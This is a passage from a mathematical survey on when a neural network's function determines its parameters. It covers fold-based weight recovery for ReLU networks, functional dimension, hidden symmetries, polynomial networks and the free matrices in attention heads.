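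The bent lines also determine the two signs. Below x₂ = 0 they are vertical, so the second neuron contributes nothing there and must be ReLU(x₂). The first neuron must be ReLU(x₁), because otherwise both neurons would be off in the lower right quadrant and that quadrant would have no folds.

For the left line, the unit vectors are (1, 0) below the crossing and (1, −1)/√2 above it, and the gradient of the second neuron is (0, 1). The equation becomes c(1, −1)/√2 − (1, 0) = w(0, 1), which gives c = √2 and w = −1. The line never meets x₁ = 0, so it has no bend that gives the first neuron's weight, but we can get that weight from the line's direction. Below x₂ = 0 the preactivation has gradient (1, 0), and only the first neuron depends on x₁, so its weight is 1. The bias is −1 because the line passes through x₁ = 1. The same method works for the right line.

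To find the outgoing weights, we can follow the function along the line x₂ = −1. The function equals 2 until x₁ = 0, falls linearly to 1 at x₁ = 1, stays level until x₁ = 2, and then rises with slope 1. Its slope increases by 1 at each bent line, at x₁ = 1 and x₁ = 2, so both outgoing weights are 1.

We still need to determine on which side of its fold each second-layer neuron is active. The increase in slope does not depend on the side, which leaves four combinations. As in the nine-parameter network, switching a neuron's side changes the function by its preactivation. Switching the first neuron subtracts u, switching the second subtracts v, and switching both subtracts u + v = ReLU(x₂) + 1. None of these is constant, so changing the output bias cannot compensate for them, and only the original combination fits. A single value of the function then gives the output bias. We have recovered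 all 15 parameters, up to the order of the neurons in each layer and the four scales.

### When the method works

Rolnick and Körding assume that neighbouring regions with different on-off patterns always have different affine functions, which they call the Linear Regions Assumption. This makes every bent hyperplane visible along its whole length. They also assume that the bent hyperplanes of any two connected neurons intersect. Under these assumptions, the folds determine the number of layers, their widths, and the weights and biases of the hidden layers, except for a set of networks of measure zero. Grillo and Montúfar correct this result for the last hidden layer, where the side on which each neuron is active can remain undetermined even then. Ruling this out requires a further condition of the kind we used for u and v.

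The method also works in practice on small networks. Rolnick and Körding's algorithm queries the network along random lines to find points where the slope changes. It fits a hyperplane around each such point, then checks distant points of that hyperplane to see whether the fold continues straight. If so, the fold belongs to the first layer. For later layers, the algorithm follows a fold to a crossing and measures how much it bends there.

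The tests covered untrained networks, networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, and networks that had memorised 1,000 random points. The method recovered the first layer very accurately in networks with up to four layers, and most of the second layer in two-layer networks. It missed some second-layer weights because the corresponding folds did not cross. The method needs precise outputs, so a network's owner can defeat it by adding noise to them.

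The crossing assumption is strong, and the example above fails it because neither bent line meets x₁ = 0. But some crossings are necessary. Phuong and Lampert (2020) point out in *Functional vs. parametric equivalence of ReLU networks* that a later neuron's fold can happen to be a complete hyperplane, and if few folds cross, nothing distinguishes it from a first-layer fold.

With a single input this always happens, since every fold is just a point. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues give the example

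$$-\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)\big) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)\big) - 1.$$

Both sides rise from −1 at x = 0 to 0 at x = 1 and are constant elsewhere. On the left, the first-layer neuron causes the bend at 0 and the second-layer neuron the bend at 1. On the right it is the other way round.

Phuong and Lampert deal with the problem by drawing a *dependency graph*, with an arrow from one fold to another if the second bends at the first. A fold in the last hidden layer has no outgoing arrows, because there are no later folds to bend at it. More generally, a fold at the start of a chain of m arrows must lie at least m layers before the last hidden layer. If every first-layer fold starts a chain as long as the number of layers allows, we can tell that these folds belong to the first layer, recover its weights, remove the layer and repeat the argument on the rest.

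They construct a network of this kind for every architecture with one output, at least two units in each hidden layer, and widths that never increase from one layer to the next. Any *general* network with the same architecture that computes the same function, even if only on a bounded open set of inputs, has the same parameters as the constructed network up to reordering and rescaling. "General" excludes a set of measure zero that contains, among others, networks whose weight matrices lack full rank.

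The theorem of Bona-Pellissier and colleagues applies to any two networks that agree on a set of inputs and both meet four conditions at every hidden layer:

- The rows of the weight matrix are linearly independent, which again means that widths cannot increase.
- Each neuron switches somewhere in the interior of the set of values that reach its layer.
- Wherever a neuron switches, the output responds to it, so the switch is visible.
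- The bent hyperplanes of later layers do not contain a complete hyperplane, so a complete one can only come from the layer under study.

The two networks then have the same parameters up to the standard symmetries. The proof again removes one layer at a time. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues show that the two-layer example meets all four conditions. But it meets neither Rolnick and Körding's crossing assumption nor the requirements of Phuong and Lampert's construction, because only one of its two first-layer folds has any arrows. However, Rolnick and Körding's result is the only one of the three that allows layers to widen.

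### Which other networks a theorem excludes

These theorems rule out only alternative networks that meet certain conditions. If a network θ satisfies Rolnick and Körding's assumptions, their reconstruction shows that no essentially different network *that also satisfies the assumptions* computes the same function. It does not rule out a network that computes the same function but in which some bent hyperplanes are partly hidden or fail to cross. The theorem of Bona-Pellissier and colleagues has the same limitation, because both networks must meet its conditions. Phuong and Lampert's theorem excludes every essentially different general network, which is a stronger result, but a degenerate network could still compute the same function.

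Degenerate networks really can behave differently. Grillo and Montúfar consider the function

$$f(x_1,x_2) = \min\{0, \max\{x_2 - x_1 + 1, -x_2\}\},$$

whose folds are three rays that start at the point (1, 0). For each ray they write down a network with two hidden layers in which that ray comes from the first layer and the other two from the second. The folds of this function therefore do not determine which layer they belong to. This is possible only because several bent hyperplanes pass through the same point, which an arbitrarily small change of the weights would undo.

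Showing that θ is identifiable in the full sense requires excluding all other parameters, including degenerate ones. Grillo and Montúfar did this for an open set of parameters in every architecture whose input and hidden layers have width at least two. The output layer can have any width, and the hidden layers can widen or narrow in any order. This refutes Phuong and Lampert's conjecture that their own theorem fails for architectures that widen, at least if the two functions agree on the whole input space.

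### Functional dimension

The theorem also settles how many independent directions of small parameter change alter the network's function. For a finite list of inputs, the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters form a matrix, whose rank is the number of independent directions in which small parameter changes alter those outputs. The largest rank over all such lists is the *functional dimension* at θ.

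It can be at most S − H, because rescaling each of the H hidden neurons is a direction in which nothing changes. Reordering does not reduce it further, since there are only finitely many orders. Grillo and Montúfar prove that every architecture covered by their theorem attains S − H for some parameters. With layer widths $n_0, \dots, n_{L+1}$, where L is the number of hidden layers, this is

$$S - H = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L+1} n_\ell\, n_{\ell-1} + n_{L+1}.$$

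The two-layer example has S = 15 and H = 4, so the maximum is 11. A digit classifier with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons and ten outputs has 89,610 parameters and a maximum of 89,410. Rescaling therefore accounts for only a tiny part of the parameter count in large networks.

S − H is the maximum functional dimension over all parameter settings, and a particular setting may have a much lower one. For example, the seven-parameter architecture in *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) has functional dimension 5 in one region of its parameter space and 2 in another.

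### How the proof works

In 2023 Grigsby and colleagues had already addressed some of these architectures, those whose layers are all at least as wide as the input. They built parameters whose bent hyperplanes cross as Rolnick and Körding's method requires. But Grillo and Montúfar found a possible gap in that construction. If a later layer is off around a crossing, the crossing exists in the network but does not appear in the function. Grillo and Montúfar's own proof therefore distinguishes the *polyhedral complex* that contains all the bent hyperplanes from the one that contains only the folds. A polyhedral complex consists of flat-sided pieces that meet along shared faces.

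We can give each piece of a fold a weight equal to the change in the output's slope across it. The weighted folds determine the function up to an added affine function. In terms of the parameters, the weight of a piece is the length of the gradient of the switching neuron's preactivation, multiplied by the combined weight of all paths through active neurons from that neuron to the output.

In the two-layer example, the line x₂ = 0 belongs to the second neuron in the first layer, whose gradient has length 1. To the left of x₁ = 1, only v is positive, so the weight of the fold is 2. Between x₁ = 1 and x₁ = 2, both u and v are positive, and the weight is −1 + 2 = 1. To the right of x₁ = 2, only u is positive, and the weight is −1. The line is straight, but its weight changes wherever a fold from a later layer crosses it. In a network with one hidden layer, each hyperplane has the same weight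 along its whole length.

The next step is to show that the weighted folds determine the order of the layers for all *generic* parameters. Grillo and Montúfar call θ generic if its bent hyperplanes are in general position and every product of its weight matrices, with any choice of neurons switched off, has the highest possible rank. Almost all parameters are generic. For generic parameters, exactly two bent hyperplanes meet at a typical crossing point, and if they come from different layers, the one from the later layer always bends there. A piece of a bent hyperplane can be invisible only if every neuron in some layer is off there.

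At a visible crossing, we therefore see either all four pieces or three of them. If we see four, the two pieces that line up belong to the earlier neuron. If we see three, the function is constant in the area around the missing piece, and the one piece that does not border this area belongs to the earlier neuron. This test uses only the function, so which fold belongs to the earlier neuron must be the same for all generic parameters that compute the function.

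This also means that if a function has a chain of L folds, in which each bends where it meets the one before, a generic network needs at least L hidden layers to compute it, however wide the layers are. Every architecture in the theorem has an open set of parameters whose functions contain such a chain.

Suppose θ is generic, its folds are all visible in some part of the input space, and enough of them cross there. With the order fixed, the same is true of every other generic parameter with the same function. The method of Rolnick and Körding, which relies on these assumptions, therefore applies to both θ and any such parameter. It shows that they agree up to the standard symmetries, except possibly for the sides on which neurons in the last hidden layer are active. Switching any of these sides would add a linear term to the function, and the rank condition ensures that this term is not zero.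 So θ is the only generic parameter for its function, up to the standard symmetries.

The remaining step is to find such a θ in every architecture. Grillo and Montúfar start with a bounded region of inputs and let the first layer cut it into slabs with almost parallel hyperplanes that do not meet inside it. All but one of the neurons face the same way and the last faces the opposite way, so at every point in the region at least one neuron is on. This is why a layer needs at least two neurons.

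The proof chooses one point on each of the n cuts made by the layer's n neurons. The layer maps these points to n linearly independent points in its n-dimensional output space, and exactly one hyperplane passes through all of them. A second-layer neuron that switches between active and inactive on this hyperplane has a bent hyperplane that crosses every cut. The proof gives each second-layer neuron a slightly different version of this hyperplane. Inside one of the slabs, the new bent hyperplanes form another set of almost parallel cuts, so the construction can continue there with the third layer. Small changes to the weights preserve all the required properties, so these properties hold on an open set of parameters.

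The last step is to exclude the degenerate parameters, which the reconstruction cannot handle. Grillo and Montúfar do this by comparing dimensions. The functions computed by parameters in the open set form a set of dimension S − H. Degenerate parameters make up a lower-dimensional part of the parameter space, so their functions form a set of dimension less than S − H, which is too small to include all the functions from the open set. After we discard the parameters whose functions a degenerate network can also compute, a smaller open set remains, and every parameter in it is identifiable among all parameters.

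### How large the identifiable set is

The "most" in the title refers to architectures, not parameters. A randomly chosen parameter has some chance of falling in the open set, but the theorem gives no lower bound on that chance, and Grillo and Montúfar list the size of the identifiable set as an open problem.

The networks in the proof are also unusual, because the neurons in each hidden layer have almost parallel incoming weight vectors. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so a freshly initialised network will hardly ever look like this. Such a network may still be identifiable, because the crossing conditions are sufficient but not necessary, as the two-layer example illustrates. Phuong and Lampert had a similar doubt about their own result, since they thought that typical networks might not have well-connected dependency graphs. That would help explain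 why networks in practice seem more redundant than one would expect from the theorem.

Layers with a single neuron are a separate, unsolved case. Everything after such a layer depends on one number, so the folds of later neurons cannot cross one another in the way the reconstruction needs. Grillo and Montúfar tentatively conjecture that some architectures with a one-neuron layer have no identifiable parameters. Even where their theorem applies, an architecture can have both identifiable parameters and another open set of parameters with hidden symmetries, and some parameters in that set belong to minimal networks.

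## Where uniqueness fails

The simplest way for a network to lose uniqueness is to have more neurons than its function needs. A network is *reducible* if a smaller version of the same architecture computes its function. It then has a spare neuron, and some of its parameters can change freely. Take a tanh network with n inputs and one hidden layer,

$$f(x) = d + \sum_i a_i \tanh(b_i\cdot x + c_i).$$

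Each of Sussmann's three conditions excludes one type of spare neuron.

| Spare neuron | What can change while f stays the same | Free dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Zero outgoing weight: a₁ = 0 | b₁ and c₁ can take any values | n + 1 |
| Constant neuron: b₁ = 0 | a₁, c₁ and d, as long as a₁·tanh(c₁) + d stays the same | 2 |
| Duplicate: (b₁, c₁) = (b₂, c₂) | a₁ and a₂, as long as a₁ + a₂ stays the same | 1 |

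ReLU networks have the same freedoms. Two ReLU neurons count as duplicates if the incoming weights and bias of one are any positive multiple of the other's.

A randomly drawn tanh network is almost never reducible, but reducible networks still matter because we rarely know how many neurons a function needs. If ten hidden neurons are enough and we train a network with twelve, every exact solution is reducible.

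### How one spare neuron connects separate solutions

The tanh version of the nine-parameter network computes 5·tanh(u) − 2·tanh(v) + 1, where u = x₁ + 2x₂ − 1 and v = 3x₁ − x₂ + 2. With two hidden neurons, its fiber consists of eight isolated points. Adding a third hidden neuron makes these solutions part of one connected set.

Suppose the third neuron starts with outgoing weight 0. Its incoming weights and bias are then free, so we can change them gradually until the neuron computes tanh(u). Neurons 1 and 3 are now duplicates, and we can shift the outgoing weight from one to the other:

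$$(5-s)\tanh(u) + s\tanh(u) = 5\tanh(u), \qquad 0 \le s \le 5.$$

At s = 5, neuron 1 has become the spare neuron. Two more moves of this kind, each using whichever neuron is spare, swap the original two neurons.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5·tanh(u) | −2·tanh(v) | spare |
| After one move | spare | −2·tanh(v) | 5·tanh(u) |
| After two moves | −2·tanh(v) | spare | 5·tanh(u) |
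| After three moves | −2·tanh(v) | 5·tanh(u) | spare |

The function stays the same throughout. Sign flips work similarly. We give the spare neuron the negated weights and bias of u and use (5 − s)·tanh(u) − s·tanh(−u), which also equals 5·tanh(u).

Farrugia-Roberts measures the distance between two equivalent parameters by the smallest number of straight segments in a path between them. Each move above takes two segments, so the first and last rows are at most six segments apart. The same argument applies to every reducible tanh network with one hidden layer, because we can always shrink the outgoing weight of a spare neuron to zero. The fiber of such a network is therefore connected, whereas the fiber of a minimal network is a finite set of points.

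If we ignore sign flips and constant neurons, the whole fiber in this example consists of six three-dimensional spaces joined in a ring by six lines. Each space corresponds to one way of placing two neurons in three positions, and its dimensions are the spare neuron's two free weights and free bias. Each line corresponds to one way of moving a neuron into the free position.

In *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021), Şimşek and colleagues prove a similar result for deeper networks. They start from a network that reaches zero loss, could not do so with any neuron removed, and has only one solution up to reordering of its neurons. If its hidden layers have widths r₁, r₂ and so on, reordering gives r₁!·r₂!··· separate solutions. Adding one neuron to each hidden layer is enough to join them all into a single connected set. With one hidden layer and h extra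 neurons, this set is a union of affine subspaces, each of dimension at least h.

Duplicated neurons also create places where training can stall. Suppose the gradient of the loss is zero for some small network. If we split one of its neurons into two copies, the gradient stays zero however we divide the outgoing weight between them, so one stationary point of the small network becomes a line in the larger one. Fukumizu and Amari studied this nesting of small networks inside larger ones in *Local minima and plateaus in hierarchical structures of multilayer perceptrons* (2000). According to Şimşek and colleagues, the subspaces of such stationary points far outnumber the subspaces of solutions when the network has only a few more neurons than it needs, but are outnumbered when it has many more.

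### Hidden symmetries in deep ReLU networks

In ReLU networks with two or more hidden layers, uniqueness fails on a set of parameters with positive volume. Grigsby and colleagues describe four mechanisms for this failure and note that their list is incomplete.

A neuron may be dead, meaning that it outputs zero for every input. From the second hidden layer on, a neuron receives a vector h with no negative coordinates. If its weights w and bias b are all negative, then ReLU(w·h + b) = 0 whatever the input. Small changes to w and b then leave the network's function unchanged, as does any change to the outgoing weights. This is not rare in narrow networks. If each weight and bias is independently equally likely to be positive or negative, a neuron with five inputs has a 1 in 64 chance of being dead for this reason alone.

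Two neurons in consecutive layers may never be on at the same time. The weight between them then has no effect, because either the earlier neuron sends 0 or the later one outputs 0 regardless. For example,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(-w\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) - 1\big) = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x-1) \quad\text{for every } w \ge 0.$$

The outer neuron is on only when x < −1, and ReLU(x) is zero there.

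A later layer can erase folds that earlier layers made. ReLU(ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) − 3) has inner folds at 0 and 1, but the outer neuron outputs zero until x = 2, so the result is ReLU(2x − 4). We can move the inner folds to −s and 1 + s, for small s, without changing the function.

The fourth mechanism involves activations that fill too little of their space. Suppose every vector h that turns a neuron on satisfies the same linear equation o·h = k. Then for any t,

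$$(w + t\,o)\cdot h + (b - t\,k) = w\cdot h + b,$$

so we can change the neuron's weights in the direction o and correct the bias. Under mild conditions, a small t also leaves the neuron off wherever it was off before. This can happen when a layer is wider than the input. If a network has two inputs and three neurons in its first layer, and a second-layer neuron is on only in one region where no first-layer neuron switches, the relevant vectors h all lie in a plane in three-dimensional space.

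All these freedoms vary across parameter space, and can differ even between two parameters with the same function. For example, a network can compute the zero function because its only neuron in the last hidden layer is dead, or because that neuron is active but has outgoing weight 0. Small parameter changes never produce a fold in the first case, but any change to the outgoing weight produces one in the second. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* gives examples of fibers (sets of parameters with the same function) along which the functional dimension varies.

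Because hidden symmetries are local, classifying the symmetries of the whole parameter space does not settle identifiability. In *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) consider maps of the whole space that leave the network's function unchanged at every parameter setting and are *quasianalytic*, a smoothness condition under which the Taylor series at one point determines the map everywhere. If all hidden layers have at least two neurons, every such map combines a fixed reordering of neurons with positive rescalings. This is the ReLU counterpart of what Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen proved for tanh, and it also covers convolutional and residual networks. The hidden symmetries do not contradict it, because none of them extends to a quasianalytic map of the whole space.

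### How common hidden symmetries are

Grigsby and colleagues estimated how often random networks fall short of full functional dimension. Searching for hidden symmetries directly is impractical, but for almost all parameter settings, a shortfall means that the parameters can vary continuously, in ways other than rescaling, without changing the function.

They used networks with one output and hidden layers as wide as the input. Depth counts the output layer, so a network of depth 4 has three hidden layers. For each architecture they drew 5,000 sets of parameters. The weights came from a normal distribution with variance 2 divided by the number of incoming connections, which is standard for ReLU, and the biases from one with variance 0.01. They then estimated the functional dimension as the rank of the derivative matrix at many random inputs.

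The inputs came from a standard normal distribution, and their number was 100 times the largest possible functional dimension. For example, a network of depth 4 and width 5 has 95 parameters (these networks have no output bias) and 15 hidden neurons. Its largest possible functional dimension is therefore 95 − 15 = 80, so it needs 8,000 inputs.

| Share of networks with full functional dimension | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
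|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 4 | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| Depth 6 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

These figures can underestimate how many networks are identifiable, because the inputs may miss a small region where some parameter matters. The computed rank can therefore be too low but never too high. Grigsby and colleagues reached the same conclusions with other numbers of inputs, which suggests that this error is small. The figures can also overestimate how many networks are identifiable, because full functional dimension excludes only continuous hidden symmetries. A network with full functional dimension may still compute the same function as an inequivalent network elsewhere in the parameter space.

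The figures also depend on the initialization, and the experiment did not include trained networks. When Grigsby and colleagues widened only the hidden layers and kept the input dimension at 5, the share with full dimension fell slightly. They suggest that a higher input dimension helps because bent hyperplanes are more likely to cross, which leaves fewer pairs of neurons that are never active at the same time. Greater depth makes the activity of individual neurons more variable, so more neurons are dead and more folds disappear.

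Dead neurons explain part of the shortfall in the narrowest networks. At depth 4 and width 5, ten neurons come after the first hidden layer, and each has a 1 in 64 chance of having only negative weights and a negative bias, so about 15% of the networks contain a dead neuron of this type. At width 15 the figure is only about 0.05%, yet a third of the networks still fall short, so there must be other causes.

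Where many networks reach the maximum functional dimension, the distribution of functional dimensions has several peaks, separated by about the width of the network. Grigsby and colleagues found this puzzling because, by their count, a dead neuron lowers the dimension by twice the width, while a pair of neurons that are never on together lowers it by only one. But their count for dead neurons assumes that another hidden layer follows. A dead neuron in the last hidden layer of these networks has only one outgoing weight, so it lowers the dimension by the width plus one. This is close to the observed gap and might explain it.

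### Minimal networks that are still not unique

Every minimal tanh network is identifiable, so removing all spare neurons restores uniqueness. For ReLU networks, this is not enough. Grillo and Montúfar proved that there is an open set of parameters whose networks are minimal but not identifiable. The converse does hold, since if an identifiable ReLU network were not minimal, we could pad a smaller network for the same function with useless neurons to get a different parameter.

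Their construction uses neurons that are always on. The last hidden layer receives a vector h with no negative coordinates, so a neuron with positive weights and a positive bias is on for every input, and its ReLU does nothing. Take two such neurons with preactivations z₁ and z₂, and let the vectors v₁ and v₂ contain their outgoing weights, with one entry per output. For any number s,

$$v_1 z_1 + v_2 z_2 = v_1\,(z_1 + s z_2) + (v_2 - s v_1)\,z_2.$$

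We can therefore add a small multiple s of the second neuron's weights and bias to those of the first, and correct the outgoing weights so that the function stays the same. Suppose z₁ = h₁ + 2h₂ + 1 and z₂ = 3h₁ + h₂ + 1, and each neuron feeds its own output with weight 1. With s = 0.1, the first neuron computes 1.3h₁ + 2.1h₂ + 1.1, and adding a weight of −0.1 from the second neuron to the first output cancels the change.

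More generally, we can mix the two neurons using any invertible 2×2 matrix close to the identity. Such matrices have four free entries, two of which correspond to rescaling the neurons and two to hidden symmetries.

Neither neuron is redundant. With two or more outputs, v₁ and v₂ can point in different directions, and then one always-on neuron cannot replace both. (With one output and outgoing weights of the same sign, one neuron could.) A quite different smaller network might still compute the same function, and Grillo and Montúfar rule this out by comparing dimensions.

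They build the earlier layers as in their identifiability theorem and give the last hidden layer at least two neurons besides the two always-on ones, with folds that cross all those of the previous layer. The function then determines all the parameters except the mixing of the two always-on neurons, up to the standard symmetries and a finite number of sign choices. The functions of these networks therefore form a set of dimension S − H − 2. Removing a neuron from any hidden layer lowers the maximum dimension by at least three, so smaller networks can compute only a negligible part of this set. Excluding that part leaves an open set of minimal networks, all with two dimensions of hidden freedom.

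The result holds for every architecture with at least two hidden layers, at least two neurons in every layer including the input and output, and at least four in the last hidden layer. The digit classifier from the previous section meets these conditions. The same architectures also have identifiable parameters, so we cannot tell from minimality whether a network's parameters are identifiable.

The open set may be very small, because a neuron with 100 random incoming weights will practically never have only positive ones. However, several neurons can easily be on for every example in a particular data set, and mixing them is then a data-dependent symmetry.

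### What is still open

Hidden symmetries occur on open sets, so the non-identifiable parameters of a deep ReLU network have positive measure. Almost every parameter with full functional dimension could still be identifiable. To make this question precise, Deng and colleagues call θ *non-degenerate* if its functional dimension is S − H. They call an architecture *generically identifiable* if, for almost every non-degenerate θ, every non-degenerate parameter with the same function is a reordered and rescaled copy of θ.

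This is weaker than the generic identifiability defined in the first section, because it doesn't cover degenerate θ. Comparing θ only with non-degenerate parameters should not matter much, though, because by the dimension argument from the previous section, almost no non-degenerate parameter computes the same function as a degenerate one.

Networks with one hidden layer are generically identifiable in this sense. In November 2026, Deng and colleagues described the question as open for deeper networks. Outside the open set that Grillo and Montúfar found, parameters with full functional dimension could have discrete hidden symmetries, which no rank computation would detect.

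Discrete hidden symmetries exist in networks with one input, one output and two hidden layers of one neuron each. Such a network has six parameters and one free scale for each hidden neuron, so its maximum functional dimension is 4. Some of its functions are flat, then sloped, then flat again. Two bend points and two heights determine each one, so the functional dimension reaches this maximum. But each also has two inequivalent parameter settings, because either bend can come from the first layer, as in the one-input example of Bona-Pellissier and colleagues. Deng and colleagues exclude this case by requiring at least two neurons in every hidden layer, but nobody has yet shown whether that requirement rules out discrete hidden symmetries.

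Even if it is, the result would apply only to networks with full functional dimension. In the experiment by Grigsby and colleagues, 95% to 99% of the random depth-6 networks lacked it.

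## Polynomial and attention networks

ReLU networks have hidden symmetries on open sets of parameters because a ReLU neuron can be off, or act linearly, for every input that reaches it. A power activation such as t² or t³ can't do this, since a polynomial that is linear on a small ball is linear everywhere. A network with power activations computes a polynomial, so finding its weights becomes the algebraic problem of determining which weights produce that polynomial's coefficients.

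The standard symmetries of polynomial networks include reordering neurons and multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by any nonzero factor $c$ while dividing its outgoing weights by $c^r$, where $r$ is the degree of the activation.

### A layer as a sum of powers

Without biases, a network with one hidden layer and one output computes

$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i\,(w_i\cdot x)^r,$$

a weighted sum of r-th powers of linear expressions. The coefficients of such a polynomial form a *symmetric tensor*, an array with r indices whose entries stay the same when we permute the indices. Each neuron contributes a tensor of the simplest kind, one of rank one. Finding the weights therefore means splitting a tensor into rank-one pieces, and uniqueness of the weights means that only one such splitting exists.

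For r = 2 the tensor is a matrix, and matrices can be split in many ways. Take the quadratic

$$p_1 = (x+2y)^2 + (3x-y)^2 = 10x^2 - 2xy + 5y^2.$$

If u and v are the two linear expressions, then cos φ·u + sin φ·v and −sin φ·u + cos φ·v have the same sum of squares as u and v for any angle φ. A single output with squares therefore does not determine the two expressions, even up to reordering and rescaling, because they can be rotated continuously. For r ≥ 3 this continuous rotation no longer preserves the sum, and decompositions with few enough terms are typically unique. Kruskal's theorem on tensor decompositions gives a sufficient condition for uniqueness.

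A second output can restore uniqueness even for squares. Suppose the network also computes

$$p_2 = 19x^2 - 8xy + 6y^2.$$

Both outputs are combinations of the same two squares. Subtracting the right multiple of p₁ from p₂ cancels one neuron and leaves a multiple of a single square. A quadratic ax² + bxy + cy² has this form exactly when b² = 4ac. For p₂ − t·p₁, this condition is t² − 3t + 2 = 0, so t is 1 or 2. The difference is (3x − y)² at t = 1 and −(x + 2y)² at t = 2. These are the two hidden neurons, up to order and scale, and comparing coefficients gives p₂ = (x + 2y)² + 2(3x − y)².

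### From two layers to many

*Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* turns this kind of argument into a test on widths and degrees. A network with d₀ inputs, d₁ hidden neurons, d₂ outputs and an activation of degree r ≥ 2 is generically identifiable if d₀ and d₁ are at least two and

$$r \ge \frac{2d_1 - \min(d_1,d_2)}{\min(d_0,d_1) - 1}.$$

With two inputs and two hidden neurons, the right-hand side is 2 for two outputs and 3 for one output, which is consistent with the example above.

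The main theorem extends the test to deep networks without biases. For each hidden layer, we apply the test to a small network consisting of that layer, the next layer, and as many inputs as the narrowest earlier layer has neurons. If every hidden layer passes, the deep network is finitely identifiable, so a typical function has only finitely many inequivalent sets of weights.

For the earlier digit classifier, with layer widths 784, 100, 100 and 10, the bound is (200 − 100)/99 ≈ 1.01 in the first hidden layer and (200 − 10)/99 ≈ 1.92 in the second, so squares are enough in both. Without biases, the network has 89,400 weights and 200 free scales, so its functions form a set of dimension 89,200. If the network had only one output, the second bound would rise to 199/99 ≈ 2.01, and that layer would need cubes to pass the test.

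A network with squared activations always passes the test if its widths never increase and it has at least two outputs. Widening after a narrow layer requires a higher degree. If a network with ten inputs narrows to two neurons and then widens to a layer of ten neurons with ten outputs, the test requires the wide layer's activation to have degree at least (20 − 10)/(2 − 1) = 10. The required degree grows linearly with the widths, whereas an earlier bound grew quadratically. A network that fails the test may still be identifiable, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The same theory covers networks with biases if we treat each bias as a weight on an extra input that is always 1.

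Surprisingly, we can check whether a deep polynomial network is identifiable two layers at a time, but this can fail for ReLU networks. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) constructs layers such that the first and second together are identifiable, and so are the second and third, but all three together are not. The second layer has only negative weights. Since it receives nonnegative numbers from the first layer, its outputs never exceed its biases. The third layer's biases are large enough to keep its neurons on for all such inputs, so we can mix these neurons like the always-on neurons in the previous section. If we remove the first layer, the second can receive negative numbers and produce arbitrarily large outputs, which switch the third layer's neurons off, so mixing them would change the function.

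### A function with inequivalent weights

Finite identifiability leaves open whether particular functions have several inequivalent sets of weights. Graziani (2026), in *Exceptional Singularities in Polynomial Neural Networks*, gives an example with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons, two outputs and squares as activations. The function is

$$f(x,y) = \big((x^2+y^2)^2,\ (x^2-y^2)^2\big).$$

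One network computes x² + y² and x² − y² in its second hidden layer, squares them and returns the results. Another returns the same outputs using the identity behind Pythagorean triples, (x² − y²)² = (x² + y²)² − (2xy)². Its first layer computes x + y and x − y, and its second layer combines their squares to form x² + y² and 2xy. The two networks compute the following values at the input (2, 1).

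| | First layer, before and after squaring | Second layer, before and after squaring | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 2, 1 → 4, 1 | 5, 3 → 25, 9 | 25 and 9 |
| Network B | 3, 1 → 9, 1 | 5, 4 → 25, 16 | 25 and 25 − 16 = 9 |

No reordering or rescaling turns one network into the other. Over the complex numbers, Graziani counts three inequivalent sets of weights. The third uses x² − y² and 2xy in the second layer. These are combinations of the squares of x + iy and x − iy, so the third set needs complex weights, and only the other two remain when weights must be real.

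Such functions can be *singularities* of the set of all functions an architecture can compute, meaning points where the set is not smooth, for example because it crosses itself. Here the set has dimension 12 − 4 = 8. Small changes to each of the three sets of weights produce a smooth eight-dimensional sheet of functions that passes through f. The tangent directions of two of these sheets at f together span at least nine dimensions, so the set crosses itself there.

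The function f is singular even though it needs every neuron in the architecture, with none idle or duplicated. In earlier cases where mathematicians had fully determined the singularities of such a set, a smaller network could compute every singular function. Since singularities may attract training, those results suggested a built-in bias towards simpler models. Graziani does not settle whether singularities like f also attract training. The derivative of the realization map has full rank at each set of weights, so a rank computation like the one Grigsby and colleagues used for ReLU would not detect the singularity.

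The construction depends on squares, and the polynomial version of Fermat's last theorem rules out an analogous identity for cubes or higher powers. Graziani conjectures that for any given widths, singularities of this type disappear once the degrees are high enough. The required degree may depend strongly on the widths, since a network with three inputs, one hidden layer of 14 neurons and one output still has such a singularity at degree eight.

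### The free matrices in an attention head

Attention layers, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text or image, have far larger symmetries than layers of ordinary neurons. The input is a sequence of vectors called tokens, $x_1, \dots, x_n$, each with E coordinates. A layer has h *heads*, and each head has a query matrix $W_Q$, a key matrix $W_K$, a value matrix $W_V$ and an output matrix $W_O$. The head gives each pair of tokens a score,

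$$s_{ab} = (W_Q x_a)\cdot(W_K x_b) = x_a^\top\, W_Q^\top W_K\, x_b.$$

For each token a, the *softmax* function exponentiates the scores and divides them by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive weights $p_{ab}$ that add up to one. The head returns $W_O W_V \sum_b p_{ab}\,x_b$, and the layer adds up the results of all heads. Usually the first three matrices have D = E/h rows and E columns, and $W_O$ has E rows and D columns.

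The layer's function depends only on the two products $W_Q^\top W_K$ and $W_O W_V$ of each head, as Ông and Bökman (2026), in *Inherent Trade-offs When Enforcing Correct Data Symmetries in Multi-Head Self-Attention*, point out. For any invertible D×D matrices A and B, the replacement

$$W_Q \to A W_Q,\quad W_K \to (A^{-1})^\top W_K,\quad W_V \to B W_V,\quad W_O \to W_O B^{-1}$$

leaves both products unchanged. A ReLU neuron has a single free scale because the activation sits between its incoming and outgoing weights and blocks everything else. No nonlinearity separates queries from keys or values from outputs, so an entire matrix can pass through. We can also list the heads in any of h! orders.

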